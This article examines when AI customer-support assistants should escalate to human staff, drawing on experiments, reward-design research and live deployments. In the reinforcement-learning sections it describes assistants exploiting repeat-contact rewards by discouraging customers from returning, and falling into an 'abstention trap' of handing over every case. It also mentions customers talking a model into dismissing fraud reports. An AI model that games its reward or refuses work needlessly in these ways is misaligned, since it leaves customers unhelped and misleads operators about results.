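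These methods work best together. Repeat contact is easy enough to track for every customer, and an audit that includes calls to customers who didn't come back can show how many failures this tracking misses. In the example, an audit would find that the assistant solved only 57% of the contained conversations. Multiplying this by the 70% containment rate gives the true resolution rate of 40%. The operator has to repeat the audit whenever it changes the assistant, because a change that makes the assistant close conversations earlier will raise the containment rate and lower the share of contained conversations that it solved.

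## Training an assistant to hand over at the right time

An operator can work out the right escalation threshold and still deploy an assistant that doesn't follow it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derived the threshold formula, but they also measured which thresholds language models follow when nobody has set one, and tested whether instructions or training can change them.

Researchers tested eight models, two from each of four families, on decisions that people had already made. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether reviewers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth set of cases was about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. The models escalated at least 68% of these dilemmas, which the researchers excluded from the main results.

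In each test, the model first read a case and made a prediction. The case came with a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that lenders approved 91% of applications with a credit score above 700. The model then saw its own prediction and chose either to act on it or to escalate to a person. By comparing results across hints, the researchers could plot how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

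These thresholds ran from 53% to above 100%. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model escalates most cases even when its prediction is certain to be right. Model size didn't predict the threshold. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, but in the Qwen3.5 family the smaller model had the lower threshold, 56% against 81%. An operator that swaps one model for another in the same family may therefore change how many customers reach staff, even if the instructions stay the same.

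The researchers then removed the hint and measured how often each model escalated on its own judgment. They used the earlier plot to find the accuracy that would have produced the same escalation rate. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, this estimate was higher than the model's real accuracy, which they count as overconfidence. The method assumes that a model applies the same threshold with and without a hint, so the count is an inference from behavior. Averages can also hide large errors. On average, GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy was 80% and its real accuracy 78%, but the estimate was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

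### Teaching a model the cost rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which puts the threshold at 75%. They also let the models reason longer before answering. The table gives the share of decisions that followed the cost rule.

| What the model had | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
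| Hint and longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and longer reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither change did much without the other. Longer reasoning alone improved its predictions but also made it escalate less.

Fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on examples of the desired output, worked better still. The examples showed each step of the calculation: taking the accuracy from the hint, working out the error rate, multiplying it by the cost ratio, and escalating if the result was above 1. Excluding exact ties between the two costs, Qwen3.5-9B then made the right decision 100% of the time, even on the film ratings, which had been left out of the training.

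Without the hint, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% overstates the model's ability because it averages over six cost ratios, and at most of them a made-up accuracy still usually leads to the right decision. At a ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so any figure from 75% to 85% leads to a handover, which is nearly always right. At a ratio of 4, where the figure matters, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

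A support assistant is usually in the same position as the model without the hint. The second message about the missing parcel doesn't state the chance that another standard answer will work, so the assistant has to infer it from the conversation and the operator's records. The experiments had no failed attempts to interpret, and the person's answer was correct by definition. They show that a model can learn to apply a cost rule to a probability, but the hard part of judging whether the standard answers have run out is estimating that probability.

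An operator could supply its own hint. Suppose a shop's records show that 400 customers wrote in again after nobody answered their missing-parcel form, and 12 of them got their parcel without help from staff. The software could then tell the assistant that customers in this position have a 3% chance of getting their parcel without staff help. The assistant would still have to recognize that a customer is in this position, but that is a narrower question, and a reviewer can check the answer.

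### What the training data would need

Ordinary support logs are a poor source of lessons about exhaustion. Customers who have run out of answers probably also tend to write longer and angrier messages, so a model trained on the logs might learn to hand over long, angry conversations. Matched conversations prevent this. In each set, the customer, the tone and the problem stay the same, and only the facts that decide the right move differ:

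| What the conversation and records show | Right next move |
|---|---|
| The customer has asked the neighbors, waited and filed the form, and nobody has replied | Hand over to the deliveries team |
| The customer has asked the neighbors, but the delivery scan is only 12 hours old | Ask the customer to wait out the 48 hours |
| The deliveries team has answered the form and asked for a signature | Point the customer to the email |
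| The customer says "I've tried everything", and the shop has no record of a form | Ask whether the customer sent the form |
| Nobody has replied to the form, but the shop now lets the assistant send replacements | Send a replacement |

Only what the operator has prepared changes in the last row; the customer's actions stay the same. Without such cases, a model may learn to hand over whenever a form goes unanswered and keep doing so after the rules change. Each conversation should also have a polite and an angry version with the same label.

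A set like this doesn't have to be enormous. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) trained a small model to handle complaints, first on 5,125 hand-screened examples and then on 1,018 pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. An assistant can learn from such pairs which of two replies is better in one conversation, but it also needs matched conversations to learn when the better reply changes.

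Cases where the assistant should check something deserve extra weight in training, because models tend to act when they should ask. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested six small models on requests that sometimes lacked necessary details. When asked to play something on Spotify without a song name or a device, a model would use the tool anyway. The researchers traced this to a built-in bias toward using tools. When they counteracted the bias inside the models, accuracy on cases that needed no tool rose by 4 to 17 points in five of the six models. Many assistants transfer users to a person by calling a tool, so the same bias could make them hand over when they only needed to ask a question.

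Conversations that train an assistant to recognize when its standard answers have run out must include answers that failed, and a model that learns to reproduce the whole conversation will learn to give those answers too. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* describes a version of this problem at T-Tech, where a model repeated the same lookup after an empty result in roughly 5% to 7% of cases. The engineers added repeated lookups to some training examples, followed by the software's warning and a sensible recovery, and excluded the repeats from what the model learned to reproduce. A shop could do the same with the assistant's useless second reply about the parcel, so that the model learns only what should come after it.

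Experienced staff should write the labels, since they know which steps customers often get wrong and what each team can do. But a simple yes or no from them is a noisy label. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) analyzed 9,370 suggestions that T-Tech's support staff had rejected over four days. Staff had rejected 37.2% of them because of a personal preference or an optional step. It would be better to ask the staff who write labels which standard answers remain and what shows that the customer has tried the others.

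Staff can also make the right decision using information the assistant doesn't have. In T-Tech's logs, about a quarter of the factual claims in staff replies lacked full support in the assistant's sources, and about half of those gaps concerned customer records. If a worker hands over a case because of a note in a system the assistant can't open, nothing in the model's input explains the label. Reviewers should therefore judge each case from the information available to the assistant and separately record anything else they needed. T-Tech used such gaps to extend the assistant's help articles and tools.

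### Rewarding the right choice

Fine-tuning trains a model to copy examples. In reinforcement learning, the model instead tries out replies, each of which gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The model's resulting behavior depends heavily on which replies earn a high reward.

Suppose an assistant earns 1 if a conversation ends without staff and 0 if it hands the conversation over. A customer has run out of standard answers, and the assistant sends another one anyway. This solves the problem for 2% of such customers, while 50% give up and 48% insist on a person. The extra answer therefore earns 0.52 on average, and an immediate handover earns 0. Even if the answer never worked, it would still earn 0.50 from the customers who give up. Whatever the percentages, another attempt never earns less than a handover, because the reward can't fall below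 zero.

Research on abstention, or training models to say "I don't know", deals with a similar flaw. If abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, a model loses nothing by guessing. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) makes the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, adjustable. Abstaining is then better whenever the chance of being right is below λ ÷ (1 + λ). With no penalty, this threshold is 0 and the model should always answer. A penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 75%, the same as when a wrong answer is four times as bad as a handover.

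*TIAR* (2026) objects that rewards of 1, 0 and −1 fix the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are, and varies the reward for abstaining with the model's success rate. A support desk can reasonably use a fixed threshold, because harder cases already have a lower chance of success. But the threshold should change when the costs do, and nobody derived the 50% figure from the costs. *RL-ADA* (2026) trains a business assistant with deductions of 1.2 for skipping an identity check and 1.8 for failing to use a required tool, and lets each operator adjust the cost of escalating. Its developers chose these values because early training runs were stable with them, so an operator that copied them would also get a threshold that nobody had derived from the costs.

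Penalizing wrong answers can also produce an assistant that hands over every case. Many of these methods generate several replies to the same question and compare each reply's reward with the group's average. Suppose that early in training, a model gives six wrong replies and abstains twice. The average reward is −0.75, so training favors the two abstentions, which scored higher. Once all eight replies abstain, they earn the same reward, and the model has nothing left to learn from. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap". A support assistant that initially solves few cases could get stuck in the same way.

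One precaution is to fine-tune the model on examples of good abstentions first. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways to do this with medical exam questions. One replaces a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", and the other replaces the answers to questions the model had got wrong. The second is closer to what support needs, because it ties abstaining to the model's own errors. Retraining may not be worth the trouble, though. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that TruthRL achieved its gains with particular data and settings, and compares retraining with simpler methods such as better instructions.

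### Waiting to see whether the customer returns

An exam answer can be rewarded at once because the question has an answer key. In support, evidence that the problem was solved arrives later, if at all. The obvious remedy is to wait a week, give the assistant 1 if the customer hasn't come back about the problem, whether or not staff took part, and subtract 0.25 for a handover to cover staff time. Handovers have to be able to earn something under this scheme, because if they still earned 0, waiting a week would not affect their reward.

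If the standard answers have run out for a customer, another one might work 5% of the time, while staff would succeed 90% of the time. If everyone with an unsolved problem came back, another answer would score 0.05 and a handover would score 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, so the handover would rightly score higher. But if 80% of them gave up, another answer would score 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.81, while a handover would score 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.73. Another answer scores higher than a handover once more than about 71% of the people with an unsolved problem give up.

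Repeat contact undercounts failures. If it is used as a training reward, the model can also exploit it, because any reply that discourages customers from coming back will score well.

Audits can correct much of this. In the example, 81% of customers don't return after another answer, but only 5% have had their problem solved. When a customer doesn't return within a week of such an answer, the reward should therefore be 5 ÷ 81, or about 0.06, instead of 1. After a handover, it should be 90 ÷ 98, or about 0.92. The average rewards then go back to 0.05 and 0.65. The operator has to keep auditing each kind of reply separately, because training will push the assistant toward whatever the last audit overrated.

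The other way to make up for the missing evidence is to train on simulated users, because the designer then knows whether the assistant had anything left to try. *MUA-RL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 if the assistant completes the task in line with the operator's instructions, and 0 otherwise. A designer could write cases in which the standard answers have run out and the correct result is a transfer to the right team. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) instead has the simulated user score its own satisfaction at the end, based on whether the problem was solved and on the user's mood. That is riskier for teaching handover, because a soothing reply could earn part of the reward.

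Rewarding real success can still teach an assistant a bad habit. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) trained an assistant on the phone support tasks in τ²-Bench. Under ordinary training, the assistant's early gains came largely from getting the user to carry out repair steps, and it used its own tools less. An assistant with this habit would give more steps to a customer who has already done everything on the list. A corrected method reduced the habit and raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50.

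### Results from live services

T-Tech's assistant, which answers questions about referral bonuses, is the best-documented case of a live support assistant trained this way. Training mostly rewarded statements that were supported by the retrieved evidence and covered what human staff had said. A handoff could receive credit only if the customer's latest message contained words that ask for a person, or if the case needed no help article and none of the model's attempts had looked up customer records. Any other handoff got zero, and even a permitted one got less credit if another attempt had produced a better written answer.

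This rule would give no reward for handing over the customer with the missing parcel, because the message is polite and doesn't ask for a person, and the assistant has to look up the form. Any written answer would score at least as well as a handoff. The assistant's instructions told it to hand over when a case needed authority it lacked, but the reward did little to encourage this.

Before launch, the engineers compared this model with one trained only on a stronger model's examples. This model gave a written answer in 88.9% of cases, compared with 60.2% for the other. But its responses, including handoffs and questions, met the customer's need less often, at 71.5% versus 80.4%. This is what one would expect if training rarely rewarded handoffs, although the two models differed in other ways too. This model's written answers were more reliable, with 8.6% flagged for unsupported claims or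 broken rules, versus 13.6%.

The live results were better than this suggests. In an eight-day randomized test, the new assistant closed 80.8% of conversations without staff, compared with 63.3% for the company's older scripted bot. Fewer customers made contact again within 48 hours (28.9%, compared with 34.1%), so the higher closure rate wasn't just due to closing conversations that came straight back. However, the gap in repeat contact narrowed to 2.9 points after five days, and this measure misses people who gave up. Satisfaction was slightly lower, at 4.38 compared with 4.45, but the difference was not statistically significant and only about one customer in ten gave a rating. The trained assistant was very likely an improvement on the scripted bot, but the test can't show whether a reward more favorable to handoffs would have done better.

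Intercom trained the model behind its assistant, Fin, with reinforcement learning based on "real resolution outcomes", according to VentureBeat. The model resolved 73.1% of issues, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4. If those outcomes included assumed resolutions, the training would have rewarded some replies that made people leave, and so taught the model less about when to hand over. Intercom's product page for Fin reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions for the next version, which is more reassuring because that figure excludes assumed ones.

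### Trained judgment or fixed rules

Some engineers would rather not let a language model decide when to hand over. A tutorial on freeCodeCamp gives three reasons: a customer can talk a model into treating a fraud report as harmless, a model update can change its decisions without warning, and a model that both decides and answers will tend to answer. The tutorial instead uses ordinary code to make the decision, as the Shenzhen system does with its counters. The differences that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found between models of the same family support the second reason.

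But code can't conclude from "I asked next door and they haven't seen it" that one of the three answers has failed. A model has to do that, and the operator has to choose how much of the decision to give it. To check an assistant's replies, *SCOPE* (2026) uses a language model to answer two narrow questions, whether the conversation warranted escalation and whether the reply escalated, and code to check that the two answers match. Giving out a phone number doesn't count as escalating. This split makes errors easier to find, although nearly all of the difficulty remains in the first question. To detect when the standard answers have run out, an operator could split that question further and ask whether each standard answer fits and whether the customer has properly tried it.

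A separate model can also decide whether to hand over, which removes the assistant's bias toward answering. *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) describes the model Intercom built to do this for Fin. It chooses between escalating, offering to escalate and letting Fin continue, and it cites any operator rule that applies. Fixed rules add further limits, such as preventing Fin from offering a person twice in a row. Yarullin reports that the model is over 98% accurate on the 90% of conversations it handles, and a larger model handles the rest.

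That number is less impressive than it sounds. Intercom's first versions learned from labels written by another language model, so a high score could partly reflect agreement with that model. If only 5% of conversations needed a person, a program that never escalated would also score 95%. Better evidence comes from a live test in which the resolution rate rose, including confirmed resolutions. But that rise doesn't show how many customers needed a person and didn't get one.

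Borovkov and colleagues use a separate model, which learned from staff, to estimate whether a worker would accept the assistant's next important action, such as sending a message or closing the case. The software acts only if the estimate is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a worker. In live use, the system automated 45% of sessions and cut staff time per customer by 39%. Staff who reviewed cases without knowing which system had handled them found no significant drop in correctness. The 45% includes customers who never replied to the last message, so, like an assumed resolution, it may count some whose problems were not solved.

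This last design, combined with some fixed rules, is the most promising for cases where the standard answers run out. Code should handle the conditions an operator can state exactly, such as a request for a person, a limit on repeated answers, or a fraud report. The trained model should estimate whether another answer will work. The threshold for handing over should be set outside the model, so that an operator can change it without retraining when the queue grows.

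T-Tech also introduced the system in stages. At first, staff approved every important action. Later, the software could act on its own during a case, but a worker still had to approve closing it and could reopen unfinished work. When a worker refuses to close a case, that is direct evidence that the software tried to close it too early, and it is collected before the customer has had a chance to give up.

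## What makes a handoff work

A well-timed escalation helps the customer only if the person who takes over can fix the problem. The best evidence comes from the Taobao experiment, which Alibaba ran in August 2024 and Wang and colleagues published in May 2026. They found that the people who took over repaired some of the assistant's failures well and others badly.

### The Taobao experiment

Alibaba picked 647 customer service workers at random and randomly assigned them to two groups, so the groups should have differed only by chance. From August 1 to 14, all of them handled their chats without the assistant. From August 15 to 31, one group of 302 supervised the assistant in standardized chats and handled the rest themselves, while the other 345 workers continued without it. Wang and colleagues used 680,676 chats to compare how each group's results changed between the two periods.

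In chats suited to the assistant, duration fell by 16.8% and ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale, relative to chats handled by workers without it. Repeat contact within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points. This rise was not statistically significant, but a real increase is possible because the margin of error runs from a slight fall to a rise of about five points. Grouping the chats by hour instead of by day gave a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points.

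These averages combine chats that the assistant finished alone with chats that a worker took over. Wang and colleagues therefore sorted 11,069 of the assistant's chats into four types. The monitoring software triggered technical escalations when a request went beyond the assistant's abilities, and emotional ones when it detected frustration or doubts about the service. In the other two types, either the worker stepped in first or nobody did. The table compares each type with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

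| Type of chat | Share of chats | Duration, as published | Duration, converted | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | no clear change | −0.858 |

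The published duration figures are changes in log duration, which are close to percentage changes only when the change is small. The converted column gives the actual percentage changes.

In technical escalations, workers made up for the assistant's limits, but this took extra time. In emotional ones, the chats took longer, more customers came back, and ratings fell by almost a full point. Chats in which the worker stepped in first did better than emotional escalations on all three measures.

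Alibaba randomized the workers but not the types of chat. For each of the assistant's chats, the researchers looked for a chat in the other group with a similar customer, worker, type of problem and opening message. This matching uses only what was known at the start, so a customer who became angry halfway through may have been paired with one who opened in the same mood and stayed calm. Emotional escalations are by definition chats that went wrong, so they would look worse than their matches even if the assistant had done no harm and the workers had tried just as hard.

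For chats with no escalation, the bias probably works in the opposite direction and raises ratings, because many of the difficult chats had moved into the other three types. Customers still rated these chats 0.858 points lower, so that result is hard to dismiss. Repeat contact barely changed, so Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how the assistant communicated rather than what it achieved.

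When each type's fall in ratings is weighted by its share of chats, chats with no escalation account for about two-thirds of the overall fall and emotional escalations for less than a fifth. An operator that wants better ratings may therefore gain more by improving the assistant's ordinary conversations than its handoffs. But repeat contact rose most clearly in the emotional escalations, so those are the handoffs that most need improvement.

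### Why workers did less for frustrated customers

Wang and colleagues also measured what workers did after taking over. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages in emotional escalations and 10.0 in technical ones. A language model that agreed closely with human annotators scored the content of those messages and rated workers as proactive in 44% of emotional escalations and 58% of technical ones. Workers also asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions in emotional escalations, although they showed about as much empathy as in technical ones.

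The researchers attribute this to learned helplessness, which means giving up after learning that effort makes no difference. By their account, the software detects frustration so late that the worker sees a customer who is already hard to win back, and tries less. Technical escalations and takeovers started by workers both came earlier in the chat, and workers put similar effort into the two. This suggests timing matters more than whether a person or the software starts the takeover.

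This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the timing, and several other explanations fit the same data. The 302 supervising workers received only 972 emotional escalations in 17 days, or about three each. That is little experience to learn helplessness from, though most had dealt with angry customers before.

Workers may also have had less work left to do. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the assistant had exchanged six or seven rounds of messages with the customer before an emotional escalation, but only about three before a technical one. If it had already asked for the order number and a screenshot, the worker had fewer questions to ask.

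Workers may instead have had no new solutions to offer, because they followed the same standard procedures as the assistant and some of the frustrated customers had probably tried them all already. Workers would then get a low score for solutions however hard they tried. The scoring could also have widened the gap, because the researchers told the model to give lower marks when a chat was very short or contained little evidence.

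Pay may also be a factor. Workers' pay for most chats included a bonus for quality, but for chats suited to the assistant it seems to have depended only on volume, so workers had little financial reason to persist with a difficult customer. The same pay rule covered emotional and technical escalations, so pay alone can't explain the difference between them.

An operator could test the timing explanation by randomly varying how early the software alerts the worker. If earlier alerts led to more effort and less repeat contact among similar customers, timing would be the likely cause. If they didn't, the operator should check whether workers have anything new to offer.

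### The workers who get the difficult cases

When an assistant takes the easy questions, the cases left for staff are harder on average. In an interview published by McMaster University's DeGroote School of Business, the interviewee says that steering customers toward chatbots leaves call center workers with angrier callers and more complex calls. Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports a study that found worse working conditions and more emotional labor in South Korean call centers after they introduced AI. Emotional labor is the effort of managing one's own feelings to keep a customer calm.

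The Taobao results are more encouraging on this point. Supervising workers' other chats were 1.8% shorter, and customers rated them 0.091 points higher. The workers switched away from these chats less often, which suggests the assistant had freed up some of their attention. However, the assistant took only a small share of the chats. If it took most of them, workers might have few easy conversations left between the difficult ones.

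Wang and colleagues discuss having some workers only supervise the assistant. These specialists might notice trouble sooner, but they would spend their days with customers the assistant had already failed to help, and their other skills might fade. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, one of the researchers, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, suggests giving workers who specialize in frustrated customers extra training, incentives and recognition.

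Pay seems like a sensible place to start. If an escalated chat takes 50% longer than an easy one but pays the same, a worker loses money by handling it properly. An operator could pay for the time these chats take, or leave them out of speed targets. It could also spread them among staff so that nobody gets several in a row.

### What the next person needs to know

Wang and colleagues include a refund chat that shows how a handoff can lose information. A customer had paid 653 for a product but received only 598 back. The assistant saw that the refund had gone through and said there was no issue. When a worker took over, the customer had to ask again where the money was, and the worker had to ask whether the order number was right before discovering that the refund had left out a service fee.

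A note saying "customer asked about refund; refund processed" would have been accurate and nearly useless. The worker needed to know that the customer was disputing the amount and that the assistant had checked only whether the refund went through. In general, a handoff note should cover four things:

1. what the customer wants
2. what the customer and the assistant have tried, and what happened each time
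3. why the assistant is passing the case on
4. what the assistant has promised

For *Hybrid Service Recovery*, Poser, Singh and Bittner interviewed six experts in customer service or chatbot development, who gave a similar list. The experts wanted a handoff to include the reason for the request, the customer's identity, the attempted solutions, relevant records and a recommended next step. Five experts then reviewed a prototype and found its summary useful, but no customers tried it.

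The summarizing instructions in *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026) also require the model to include identity checks, exact amounts and deadlines, and to leave out anything nobody stated. If the note contains a guess, a worker may treat it as an established fact.

*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) adds the event that triggered the handoff, such as the assistant repeating the same action. Xu's prototype succeeded in 84% of its runs, compared with 76% for a version without monitoring. Almost all of this improvement must have come from something other than handoffs, because the prototype made only three in 517 runs, and one of those succeeded.

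For the missing parcel, the assistant could send the deliveries team this note:

| Part | Note to the deliveries team |
|---|---|
| Request | The customer's parcel hasn't arrived. The carrier lists it as delivered. The customer first wrote to us on Monday of last week. |
| Tried so far | The customer reports asking the neighbors without success. More than a week has passed since the delivery scan. The customer filed the missing-parcel form last Thursday. Our records confirm this and show no reply. |
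| Reason for handoff | All three standard answers have failed. I can't approve a refund while the carrier lists the parcel as delivered. |
| Promises | I told the customer that you would email by noon tomorrow, Wednesday, and that they wouldn't have to explain the problem again. |
| Decision needed | Can we refund or replace the order? I haven't asked which the customer would prefer. |

The note separates what the customer reports from what the shop's records confirm. The team can't check the conversation with the neighbors, but it doesn't need to ask about the form. The last line makes clear that the team has to decide, so nobody treats the note as only information and closes the case.

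The note also leaves out the customer's mood. If workers try less when they expect a customer to be hard to win back, a note that opens with "frustrated customer" could also reduce their effort. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but the label wouldn't help anyone find the parcel. A threat or a sign of serious distress would belong in the note, because it might change what the worker should do.

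### Do notes help?

The best evidence on notes comes from Airbnb, where the handoffs are between human workers. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes software that writes notes while a case is going on. A language model adds a line when it finds new information, and a second model removes trivial lines. Workers can correct the notes, and the first model builds on their corrections.

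Airbnb introduced the software at some sites and compared them with sites that used a summary written at the end of the conversation. Handling time fell by 3% overall and by up to 9% in the most complex cases, which involved at least three workers. Airbnb didn't assign the sites at random, so other differences between them may have contributed. But the larger reduction in complex cases is consistent with the notes sparing each new worker from reading the whole history.

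Reviewers also scored the model's notes higher for completeness, at 0.87 out of 1 compared with 0.62 for staff notes. This is a good reason to have the assistant draft the handoff note, especially since it has already processed the conversation.

In one Airbnb case, a guest had several complaints, including a nest of aggressive wasps. The case moved between chat, phone and email and involved at least four workers. One worker read the notes and asked for photos or video. The next checked the emails for the video and asked for a hotel receipt, and a specialized team then paid the guest back. According to Wu and colleagues at Airbnb, nobody asked the guest to repeat information they had already given.

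Sparing customers this repetition seems worthwhile, though there is less evidence that they notice. Their willingness to recommend Airbnb didn't change measurably after the software arrived. But that measure covers their whole experience with the company, so it could easily miss a modest improvement in handoffs.

Promises need particular care. The Airbnb team had an expert check 522 cases for errors, including promises missing from the notes. These omissions were rare, but ordinary reviewers caught only about a third of them, and a language model caught 58%. To avoid relying on reviewers, an operator can have its software store each promise as a separate record with a deadline. The software can then alert the deliveries team if no one has emailed the customer by 11 a.m. on Wednesday.

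A complete note still doesn't guarantee that the worker has understood it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looks at how products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce hand over conversations. All three can pass on the conversation history or a summary, but their documentation doesn't describe any test of the worker's understanding.

The worker can easily check the handoff by first restating the problem: "I can see that your parcel is still missing and that nobody has answered your form from Thursday. I'm looking into a refund now." The customer can then correct any mistake immediately, without telling the whole story again.

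### What to tell the customer

Customers also need to know whether a person has taken over. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023), in *More Than a Bot?*, tested this in 2019 with 8,966 customers of a telecommunications company. The company's chatbot introduced itself as automated, but when its confidence in interpreting a message was low, a worker answered through the same chat window. Before the study, the company hadn't told customers that workers did this.

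The researchers randomly divided customers into four groups. One group read at the start that a human colleague would answer if the chatbot couldn't. A second group got a message only when a worker stepped in. It said that a colleague would reply "shortly". The third group got both messages, and the fourth got neither.

| What customers read | Words per customer message | Staff replies per chat |
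|---|---|---|
| Neither message | 7.1 | 0.74 |
| Message at the start | 8.8 | 1.03 |
| Message when a worker stepped in | 7.2 | 1.02 |
| Both messages | 8.9 | 1.26 |

Customers who knew from the start that a person might read their messages wrote longer ones. In a follow-up experiment, Gnewuch and colleagues found that people who knew about the staff cared more about making a good impression. The chatbot handled natural, detailed messages poorly, so more messages went to staff. The researchers estimated that telling customers about the staff raised the cost of staff involvement by 38% to 70% but made no significant difference to how well the company solved their problems.

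This is a weaker reason for not telling customers about the worker today, because language models can read full sentences and much of the extra work may have disappeared. Longer messages also don't explain all of the extra work. Customers who learned about the worker only at the handover wrote about as briefly as those who learned nothing, yet they still received more staff replies. Once a worker has taken over completely, a more detailed message makes the worker's job easier.

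Most participants in the follow-up experiment wanted to know when a person was involved, and said they would feel fooled if they found out later. Landymore, in *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI*, describes callers who yell at human workers and hang up because they think they are talking to a machine. The operator should announce the change clearly and have the worker give a name. Customers will have no reason to believe the announcement if the operator has ever given its assistant a human identity.

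The customer should also know how long the wait will be. "Shortly" was fair in the telecommunications study because workers took about 50 seconds to reply on average. It would be misleading for a deliveries team that answers the next day. Gnewuch and colleagues didn't compare "shortly" with a specific time, but a specific time lets the customer know when to stop waiting and write again.

An average is a poor basis for that promise. Suppose the deliveries team answers half of its cases by 10 a.m. and 95% by noon. If the assistant promises a reply by 10, half of the customers will get theirs late. If it promises noon, one in twenty will, and the software can warn those customers before the deadline passes.

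### When no one is free

A handoff can work at night or when every worker is busy, as long as someone becomes responsible for the case. The scoring rules in *SCOPE* sensibly count a case as escalated if the assistant opens a ticket for a human specialist or tells the customer that a person will contact them. They don't count only giving out contact details, because that leaves the customer to start over.

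A ticket is also safer than a live queue when the wait is long, since some customers leave a queue without telling anyone. With a ticket, the case stays open after the customer closes the window, and the worker can reply by email. For the missing parcel, a ticket is better than a live transfer even during the day, because the deliveries team needs time to check with the carrier.

The experts who spoke to Poser and colleagues considered it essential that customers could ask for a person at any point. But one of them thought that a company with too few staff shouldn't offer this from the beginning, because too many requests could overwhelm the workers. Although that risk is real, hiding the option affects customers who have run out of answers as much as those who haven't tried any. It would be better to offer everyone a later reply and respond first to customers whom the standard answers haven't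 helped.

Another expert wanted customers to provide basic information, such as a case number, before the handover. This saves time if the customer has the number at hand. But the assistant should look up what it can and pass the case on even if a detail is missing. Otherwise a customer who can't find the number is stuck with an assistant that can't help any further.

### When the person can't do more

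Better notes and clearer announcements don't answer the objection that the person may have no more authority than the assistant.

Workers did well in Taobao's technical escalations while following standard procedures, but they had procedures for requests that the assistant couldn't handle. This shows that people can help when they have more options than the assistant. It doesn't answer the objection, because it gives little evidence about workers who have the same options.

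Some evidence suggests that a person helps even without more authority than the bot. *Who did what and when?* reports two experiments in which customers were less satisfied when a chatbot tried to make up for a failure than when a human employee did. The difference was larger for symbolic remedies, such as an apology, than for economic ones, such as compensation. Bain & Company, a consultancy, argues that customers also find a refusal less legitimate when it comes from a bot. This is an opinion, but it fits the experiments.

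So a worker without special authority may be useful when a customer wants an apology or wants a person to confirm that a refusal is final, though neither will solve a problem such as a missing parcel. For a customer who needs a refund, the same experiments suggest that, if it matters less who provides compensation, the operator can let the assistant approve small refunds without a handoff.

When the refund is too large for that, the case should go directly to a team that can approve it. Suppose ten customers with missing parcels first reach a general support worker who can settle two of the cases, and passing on the others takes a day. Eight customers then wait an extra day so that the deliveries team has two fewer cases to handle. Cases should go to the general worker first only if that worker can settle many more of them, or if the deliveries team is badly overloaded.

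If nobody on staff can approve the refund, the operator has to give someone that authority. Until it does, the assistant should tell the customer plainly that the company won't pay.

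## What a user is owed when the assistant cannot help

When an assistant can't help, the user might be owed any of three things. They cost very different amounts, so it helps to keep them apart:

1. notice, which means the assistant tells the user that it can't help
2. a route, which means the user also learns how to reach someone who might
3. a person on demand, which means that anyone who asks for a person gets one, whether or not the assistant thinks it necessary

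When an assistant can't help, telling the user so takes the operator almost no effort and lets the user stop trying and look elsewhere. Assistants don't always do this. In the XYEval tests, some models never told the customer that a request was against policy.

A contact route helps users only as much as the replies they get through it. The customer with the missing parcel had a web form from the first Monday, but nobody answered it.

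The claim that users should be able to reach a person on demand is the most disputed, because it takes the handover decision away from the assistant. An operator can tell users that the assistant cannot help and give them a route to further help, while still letting its software decide who gets through to staff.

### "Doom loops" at American banks

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American agency that oversees consumer finance, described "doom loops" in its 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance*. In a doom loop, a chatbot keeps repeating unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a person. By then, all ten of the largest commercial banks used chatbots, and about 98 million people had used one in 2022.

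One person complained to the agency about a collection notice for a debt they said they didn't owe. The phone menu asked for account details, and the online chat kept telling them to log in, but they had no account. Another person had a card payment due that day. The virtual assistant kept taking them back to where they started, and they expected a late fee.

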